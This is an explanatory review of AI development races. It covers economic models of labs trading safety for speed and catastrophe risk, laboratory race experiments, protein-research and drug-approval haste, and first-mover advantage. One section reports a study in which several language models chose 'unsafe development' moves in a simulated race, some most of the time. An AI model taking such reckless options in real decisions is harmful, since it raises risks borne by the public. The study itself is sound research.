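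In general, a racing lab's hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, it is r. The table shows the results with both causes of racing, with only one, and under a common rule. The 37 months in the second row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

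| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

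Neither these numbers nor those in the other race models are estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The first row is therefore an input, and the other rows show what would change if the labs' incentives changed. The common rule comes close to stopping capability research for almost six years. It maximizes the labs' joint profits, and Gan doesn't count benefits to customers or harm to the public.

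Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. Removing it after the hazard externality has been removed closes only 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much relative weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. When Gan's model starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44% and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

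Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into research and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four put in the maximum of 95% and have an 81% chance. The reason differs from the one in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power but assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

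In some conditions the calibration fails, meaning that no value of κ would make racing labs choose to put half their computing power into research:

| Assumption | Value Gan uses | Calibration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | below about 13 months |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | below about 11.8% |
| Probability that remains if labs first pause for 12 months | 40% | above about 49% |
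| Share of the danger that comes from having capable models in use, not from training stronger ones | 50% | above about 79% |

Labs can still race when the calibration fails. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the takeoff to nine or 12 months, labs race at the maximum of 95%. A short takeoff makes each month more dangerous, so hurrying through it looks safer. The limit on the probability of catastrophe is a more serious problem for applying the model, because Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

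Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which asks AI companies for safety audits but does not limit their speed, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race. If audits made every lab raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs in the model would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on speed, combined with the same safety effort, would lower it to 4.1%.

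This result partly follows from how Gan set up the model. The labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by moving all their remaining computing power into research. Unlike Gan's audits, an audit that could block a training run would also affect speed. Even without a speed limit, audits that raised safety effort this much would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points.

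Open publication works better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance them all together. This would remove both causes of racing, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the head start. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

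### When slowing down together is stable

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge.

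Suppose that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 3% a month and lowers its rival's by 2%. Safety advances half as fast, so a firm that paces itself to match safety has half of each effect. Each firm's profits grow by 1% a month if both race and by 0.5% if both pace, so racing together is worth an extra 0.5% a month to each. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, 1.5% a month, because it forgoes half of its own 3%.

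These two figures separate Fudenberg and Koh's three regions if the monthly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. When the risk is below 0.5% a month, only racing is stable, because both firms earn more by racing than by pacing even after allowing for disaster. Between 0.5% and 1.5%, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1.5%, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed. In general, the limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety relative to a racing firm, α is the growth a firm gets from its own progress and β is the growth it loses from its rival's progress.

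A risk of 0.4% a month is nearly 5% a year, which the public might find intolerable, but in this example no voluntary pacing would last. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, firms are more patient or the danger is greater. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would itself be dangerous.

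In the middle region, the firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the firm's progress. A firm that cheats builds a lead during the lag and keeps it even after the rival starts racing too. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 2% a month and the danger is 1% a month, pacing survives a lag of up to about 40 months. If the danger is 0.6% a month, pacing survives a lag of only about seven months. Outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could in effect shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

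*Racing to the precipice* found the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In its model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that sees a rival being careful cannot respond later by being more careful itself.

Even well-informed firms may keep racing if they distrust each other. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects that the other may never stop. In one case, each firm would want to stop at once if its rival did, but when trust is low, both race until disaster comes. When trust is moderate, they may either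 stop at once or race forever. Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can then make stopping harder at first, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

The models differ on what happens if one firm slows down alone. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

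Gan finds a weaker response from rivals. If one of three labs nearly halts its research, as the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Part of the difference probably comes from what slowing down means in each model. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety compete for the same resources, so a firm that slows down also becomes safer, and a rival under less pressure can do the same. In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed, so a lab that slows down uses its spare computing power to serve customers, and its rivals slow down only if they have less to gain from speed.

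Whether rivals slow down in response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs drops back, the other two are in a closer contest, where a month's lead changes the odds more, and this encourages them to speed up. But each is also more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. For a small slowdown, the second effect is stronger if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one lab's own business, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize must be worth more than three such businesses, and with five more than 15. Gan's main example is exactly at the limit for three labs, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and slow down only when the first lab's restraint is large.

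The two results are therefore compatible when there are few labs or the prize is very large, because the published summaries of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work give the direction of rivals' response but not its size. They conflict when there are many labs and the prize is modest, because rivals in Gan's model would then respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's response depends on what its rival plans to do. They calculate one case in the middle region, where a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 had it raced throughout. In this example, a firm unsure of its rival's plans could therefore test them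 by slowing down, at the risk of earning 1.5% less.

The models also differ on whether firms would keep a joint pledge. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a pledge can hold without outside enforcement if the danger is great enough and the firms detect a breach soon enough. The results differ because the labs in Gan's model set their research level only once, so they cannot punish one that cheats. Real labs can change course within weeks, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would first have to notice the breach, which is harder with several labs than with the two in that model.

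## Experiments on competition, haste and quality

The race models assume that firms take more risk when they have a rival, and that hurried products are worse. Researchers have tested the first assumption mainly in laboratory games, and the second with records of scientific work and drug approvals.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them to race imaginary companies to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced the company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then ended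 at a random point. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

At the end, only winning or tied players could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

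Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose the safe move more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict that player's moves. But unsafe moves were about equally common at both risk levels, and players' choices of gamble did not predict their moves.

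The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in that group chose the unsafe move more often than those in the other two groups, so people did respond to a large enough difference in risk. One chart's caption gives the opposite direction, but the paper's regression estimates and discussion both support the result reported here. This comparison is weaker than the registered one because the 10% group was recruited in a separate wave.

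The rules may explain why raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every round will tie and finish with 59 points. A single unsafe move is enough to win outright, and it brings only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum is 90%. That one move raises the player's expected score to about 99.

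After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They chose these exploratory tests after seeing some results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. In the most detailed regressions, a player who had just played safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival's last move was unsafe. In the type of regression registered in advance, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

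The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third (p = 0.048), in a regression that controlled for the player's first move of the game. Without that control, the effect of position is no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

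The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to study in this game because playing unsafe is how players get ahead. The rules also give trailing players an extra reason to play unsafe. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can earn the higher pay without risk. A struggling AI company can rarely act without risk, because its customers can still sue.

### Language models in the same race

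*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models chose it most often, between 73% and 83% of the time.

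A model's average can be close to the human one even if it plays very differently. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most of the models varied little. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the human games with a different statistical method and again found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' moves depended more on the maximum risk.

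The researchers also ran races with three to five companies. When the prompt did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described an executive with a strong taste for gambles, with unsafe moves in 63% of decisions when leading and 50% when last. Adding more companies did not consistently raise or lower the share of unsafe moves.

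A language model can also choose plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked for this most thoroughly with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly in 97% of tests, but correctly worked out the current state of the race in only 37% and the expected payoff of a move in 17%. Larger models probably do better, but the result is still a reason not to treat a language model's moves as evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

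Game theory did not predict the human players well either. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which successful strategies spread. According to Pham and colleagues, the main version of that model predicts 98% unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%. Real players showed no difference between the two risk levels. The model came closer to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han included a lot of random choice.

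### Comparing players with and without a rival

Because every player in both studies had at least one rival, the races can show how people and models behave when competing, but not whether competition made them take more risk than they would have taken alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit. In the older contest experiments they review, people generally took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the reward, though the size of the effect depended on the details of the contest.

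*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared players with and without rivals in a laboratory game. Players collected pieces of evidence and then guessed a hidden fact. Some earned money for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a competitor who guessed first. As Tiokhin and Derex had predicted in their preregistration, competition made players guess sooner and less accurately. In a second version, players had to solve arithmetic problems to obtain each piece of evidence. Players with rivals saved time by gathering less evidence, but there was no clear sign that they also solved the problems faster.

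### Haste in protein research

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein looked for the same effect in working laboratories. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They have good reason to hurry because a team that comes second receives 21% fewer citations, according to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025).

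The archive suits this kind of study because software scores the quality of every structure. Hill and Stein combined three scores into an index. A scientist cannot improve any of the three by writing a more persuasive paper. The first measures how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, the second measures how well the finished structure fits data that the scientist had set aside as a check, and the third counts physically implausible bond angles.

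Competition is harder to measure because teams keep their work secret, so Hill and Stein first estimated each project's potential. They used facts available before the work started, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. As expected, more promising projects attracted more rivals. About 10% of projects at the 90th percentile of potential were in a race, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile. A project counted as being in a race if a second team had already deposited the same or nearly the same structure when the first team's came out.

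Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, when the typical time from collecting the data to depositing the structure was 22 months. These structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop that large would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

The quality gap shrank by only a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work out. Most of it also remained when they compared projects under the same senior scientist, so careless people choosing famous problems is not the whole explanation.

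Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These are publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. Quality was lower for more important proteins, but the decline was smaller in these groups than among other scientists. If important proteins were only harder to work on, the two declines should have been equal. The difference between them is 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a cautious estimate of how much competition lowers quality.

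The structural-genomics groups also worked faster, taking about seven months on average while other scientists took 20, and their quality scores were slightly better. Their proteins were simpler and they seldom stopped to write a paper, so the comparison isn't a fair test of speed, but it does show that short projects aren't always careless.

Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than the others but were of practically the same quality, which fits the argument less well. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the rivals they fear, whereas the archive records only the rivals who nearly finished. In their survey, structural biologists estimated a 57% chance of a competitor for a moderately important project and 72% for a major one, far above the share of projects that end in a recorded race. If people in AI companies overestimate their rivals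 in the same way, they could rush into a market that nobody else was about to take.

In an experiment within the same survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a half-finished project. They told some of them, at random, that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. The first group expected to finish in 17 months and the second in 11. Yet the second group planned only 3.4% fewer of the listed quality checks, and 5% to 10% fewer of the most demanding ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists in other fields gave similar answers in a wider survey with 8,237 responses.

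The experiment randomly assigned which scientists heard about a rival, so it avoids bias from some proteins being harder than others. But it records only what scientists say they would do, and fewer than one in ten of those invited to the wider survey replied. The small drop in checks could mean that competition mostly reduces idle time. It could also mean that scientists under pressure still do each check but less thoroughly, which yes-or-no answers would not show.

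### The cost of doing the work twice

Hill and Stein found that later scientists' improved versions of the same proteins closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. But an improved version took three years to appear on average, and the scientists usually had to start again with a new crystal.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure is based on about 19,000 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the high one on about 55,000 at $160,000. The high figure is probably an overestimate, because it includes every repeat and only about 20,000 of them improved on the original. Those improved repeats cost about $2.5 billion at $120,000 each, the cost per structure that Hill and Stein prefer. None of these figures subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure sooner or adds the value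 of drugs that chemists might have developed earlier from a better one. By a common rule of thumb, more than a third of the structures from ordinary laboratories are too blurred for designing drugs.

Structural biologists once had a way to avoid these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, which is the most uncertain part of the work, other teams usually left that protein alone, so the first team could take its time over the rest. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to keep up when each side can see what the other is doing, which may explain why the custom had worked. According to *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, some journals now try to reduce the pressure by promising to publish good work even if another team has just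 published the same finding.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulators face deadlines but no competitors, so their decisions offer evidence about haste alone. In 1992 a new law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications within a fixed time, at first six months for urgent drugs and 12 for the rest. Approvals then began to cluster in the weeks before the deadline.

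*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are very rough because few drugs are withdrawn. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

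FDA staff disputed the paper's data and conclusion in a letter to the same journal a few months later. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs the agency had approved just before a deadline.

Difficult cases take longer to review, however, so a drug that the FDA approves just before a deadline may be riskier for reasons unrelated to haste. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by comparing drugs by the date of approval. Regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, although no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, and the link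 was strongest for those reviewed fastest.

Haste is a more likely explanation here than in the earlier work, because a drug's inherent risks do not depend on how close Christmas is. But officials still choose which files to clear before a holiday, and they may choose the ones they have argued over longest.

Studies of overall drug review speed have had mixed results. Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found more serious side effects among drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no such link. The evidence that last-minute decisions are worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that quick reviews are.

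### Patients who had to wait

Congress wanted faster reviews because patients were going without useful drugs. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated the benefits and harms of the 1992 law and its first renewal. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using extreme assumptions about the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, they put the loss at about 56,000 years at most. On these figures, the faster reviews did at least three times as much good as harm.

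Both sides of the comparison have weaknesses. The gain is an economic value converted into years of life, not a count of patients who survived. The loss leaves out people harmed by drugs that stayed on the market. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the FDA became faster partly by doing more work at once. The benefits of that added capacity don't justify rushing decisions to meet a deadline.

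COVID-19 vaccines show how much harm waiting can do. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use, or more than a million a month on average. The rush to develop the vaccines also produced errors. Hill and Stein give the example of AstraZeneca, which accidentally gave some volunteers in its vaccine trial half doses, probably because of the extreme time pressure. Scientists said the mistake made them less confident in the results, and only a new trial with new volunteers could have corrected it.

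Regulators hear more about the harm from approving a bad drug than about the harm from delaying a good one. People injured by a drug can usually name it, as the victims of thalidomide could, but someone who dies waiting for a treatment may never know it existed. The firm with the insurance claims agent is in a similar position. If it releases a faulty agent, households that miss a deadline will complain. If it waits a year, other households will give up on refused claims they could have won, and none of them will blame the firm.

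### How far AI products are similar

Hill and Stein would expect competition to lower quality in other fields under three conditions. People must agree on which projects are valuable, so that they crowd into the same ones, coming second must be costly, and extra time must reliably improve the work. Coding assistants and general chatbots clearly meet the first condition. A greenfield market may not, because its value is still uncertain and fewer firms will have noticed it. The claims firm might therefore face less of a race before its launch than after it, when other firms could see from its success that the market is valuable.

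Whether extra time improves an AI product depends on what is wrong with it. A protein's shape doesn't change in response to the scientist studying it, so structural biologists can learn almost everything they need before they publish. The protein results are therefore a better guide to faults that testing can reveal than to the harms Gans describes, which depend on how people respond to a product.

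Haste also does less harm when the work is easy to repair. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had rushed and covered only half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Much of an AI product is like the survey, because a firm can add a missing check to its software and send the new version to every customer the same day. A flaw from training the underlying model is more like a protein structure based on a bad crystal, and removing it may require retraining the model.

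The quality of a protein structure is also easier to judge than that of an AI agent. Scientists hurried even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores in the archive. Buyers of an AI agent have no such scores for most of what matters to them, so its maker risks even less by hurrying.

A faulty AI product, like a faulty drug, can injure people before anyone understands why. But a drug company must complete trials and satisfy a regulator before it sells anything, and the deadline studies compare only drugs that passed. They measure the effect of a little less care at the end of a long review. Most AI products have no such outside review, so hurrying one could do more harm than the drug figures suggest. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a review of the claims agent before launch would cover only its first version.

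## Records of how far being first has paid

In Choi and colleagues' worked example, two firms are certain to race only if a firm that releases early keeps more than about 78% of the market they later share. If it would keep less than about 64%, both wait. Marketing researchers have measured the market shares of real pioneers for decades, and their results depend heavily on which firms they count.

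### Counting the pioneers that failed

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units. In one study of consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Almost half of all the pioneers in the database led their markets.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found two faults in this evidence. PIMS covered only businesses that still existed, and leaving out the pioneers that had failed created a survivor bias that makes pioneering look safer than it is. Managers also classified their own businesses, and 52% said theirs was "one of the pioneers", including several competitors in the same market.

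Golder and Tellis instead used books and magazines, preferring those written while each market was forming. They studied 50 product categories and, in 36 of them, identified the first firm to sell the product. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand name. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only 11% of them still led their markets. The survivors alone averaged 19%, so survivor bias explains about half the gap between 10% and the PIMS figure.

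Most of the rest probably comes from people mistaking a successful follower for the pioneer once the original has disappeared. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers did, and Trommer's Red Letter light beer was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite.

The answer also depends on how broadly a market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, because 3M's Thermofax came out nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis defend broad categories because, if categories are narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something and nobody could show that pioneering fails. ChatGPT is hard to classify for the same reason. It was the first popular assistant built on a large language model, but companies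 had been selling chatbots for years.

Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Only 8% had failed, their average share was 28%, and just over half still led their markets. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others explore a market first.

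That advice goes further than the comparison supports. Early leaders are by definition firms that had already succeeded, so the group leaves out all the followers that entered at the same time and failed. Lieberman and Montgomery cite studies in which most entrants of any kind eventually fail, and a review that found no link between order of entry and long-term survival. Golder and Tellis describe a study of Iowa newspapers in which this kind of selection changed the result. In towns where the newspaper market succeeded, the first paper outlived the second, but across all markets the two lasted equally long. Pioneers often fail, but perhaps no more often than the firms that follow them.

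### Market share, profit and skill

Among firms that survive, the first to enter a market usually sells more than the second. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study of money market funds, which are easy to copy, in which the first fund of its type had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. In a study of consumer brands that Golder and Tellis describe, the second entrant's market share was 71% of the pioneer's. Counting only the first two firms, the pioneer's share is about 60% in the first study and 58% in the second. With shares like these, both firms in Choi and colleagues' example would wait, although a longer-lasting lead would make a race more likely.

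A larger market share doesn't always mean more profit. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneering businesses kept their extra sales but had higher costs than later entrants. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. Boulding and Christen conclude that being first is, on average, a long-term disadvantage.

A firm might reasonably choose to be first anyway. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the first 13 years provide 71% of the value of a steady income that lasts forever, so the later annual loss would have to be about two and a half times the early annual gain to cancel it. The AI market also changes so fast that a product may not last 12 years. On the other hand, Boulding and Christen also used PIMS data, so their figures leave out pioneers that had closed and were earning nothing.

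Pioneers may also do well because able firms tend to go first. Samsung entered each new generation of memory chips before its rivals and used the profits to prepare for the next, so the effects of its skill and its timing are hard to separate. In one of the PIMS studies, the link between pioneering and market share disappeared once the researchers accounted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. Being first could still have helped, because a head start may be what made the product better.

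Lieberman helped to popularise the term "first-mover advantage" in a 1988 article with Montgomery. But in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, he now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", and that researchers still have no good way to account for those that went out of business.

### When an early lead lasts

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that a lead lasts only if something specific protects it. In 1988 they named technology that rivals cannot copy, control of scarce assets such as good locations, and switching costs. Ten years later they added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They think a pioneer is unlikely to gain any advantage in a new market with none of these.

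Even a protected lead can disappear when the technology changes. A study of European mobile operators, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67% of pioneers in durable goods had failed, compared with 28% in consumables such as soap and soft drinks. They attribute the difference to faster technical change in durables.

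*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* studies pioneers in 36 product categories. They had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They did better where customers cared about variety and worse where customers cared about quality. This makes sense because a better product can take the whole market if everyone agrees it is best, whereas a pioneer that suits a particular taste can keep the customers who share it. AI models have mostly competed on quality, as measured by benchmarks, which is the worse case for a pioneer.

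Rivals also arrive sooner than they used to. According to a study of 46 major innovations that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, a new product had the market to itself for nearly 33 years on average at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. Followers spend less than the pioneer, who has already paid to find out what works and to explain the product to customers. In an older study, imitating a patented innovation cost about 65% of what the pioneer had spent.

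A pioneer can also enter the market before the products it depends on are ready. Some makers of chip-printing machines were first to enter a new generation and failed because other companies had not yet perfected the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed. The firm with the insurance claims agent could have similar trouble if most insurers still handled appeals by post and telephone. It would have to pay people to handle those appeals, while a firm that entered three years later might not.

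The right timing depends on the firm as well as the market. Lieberman and Montgomery report that established companies are often better off as fast followers when a product is entirely new, since they already have the sales force and factories to catch up. A startup has neither, so going first may be its best chance. It may also plan to sell itself to one of those followers. If the buyer then dropped the brand, Golder and Tellis would count the startup as a failure, even if its founders got rich.

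### What scientists lose by coming second

Researchers can rarely compare two firms that made the same thing and differed only in timing. *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists, comes close to such a comparison. The Protein Data Bank keeps each new structure hidden until about the time its paper comes out. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. The losers had therefore finished the work independently, and the winner was hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige.

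Losing the race to publish hurt research teams less than the usual talk of a winner-takes-all contest implies. Beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, which left the winner with about 56% of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap came from the decisions of journal editors, which left the losers' papers in less prestigious journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only about 4%. When one team was better known than the other, reputation mattered more than timing. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

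Scientists expected losing a race to hurt them much more than it did. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that a rival had beaten them to a promising result. On average they expected 59% fewer citations than the winner and a 67% chance of publishing at all, but 85% of beaten projects were published. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, although this happened to only 3% of projects. Because the imaginary rival had published in *Science*, the real races most like the imaginary one may be a better comparison than the average race. In those races, the chance of being beaten was 8%, 98% of the losers published, and they received about 14% fewer citations.

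An exaggerated fear of losing could start a race by itself. These scientists expected the winner to take about 71% of the pair's citations, but the true figure was 56%. In Choi and colleagues' example, a firm that expects a pioneer to keep 71% of the market will release early if it thinks its rival will. If it expected 56%, it would wait whatever its rival did. AI executives may judge their own races better than biologists do, but they have less evidence, because no archive records how earlier AI races ended.

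Hill and Stein also followed teams that were beaten while they were still working. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited their results. They often used the winner's structure to help solve their own, and they wrote more about what the protein does. Their citation penalty was 28%, only somewhat larger than that of the other losers. An AI firm that comes second can also study the product that beat it and offer something a little different.

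### AI assistants for consumers

ChatGPT has kept far more of its market than most pioneers. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues) tracked the phone apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. In the final month, ChatGPT had about 392 million daily users, or 78.5% of the total. Google's Gemini had about 12.5% and Anthropic's Claude about 0.5%. Counting only ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT had 86% of the users, above the level at which a race becomes certain in Choi and colleagues' example.

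ChatGPT's lead in app revenue was larger still. It earned 2.4 cents per user per day, while Gemini earned less than a fifth of a cent and Claude 7.6 cents. Multiplied by the number of users, these rates give ChatGPT about 97% of the three apps' income. Google can afford to earn almost nothing from Gemini because the app keeps people where Google can show them ads. That makes Gemini a dangerous rival for a company that depends on its assistant for income.

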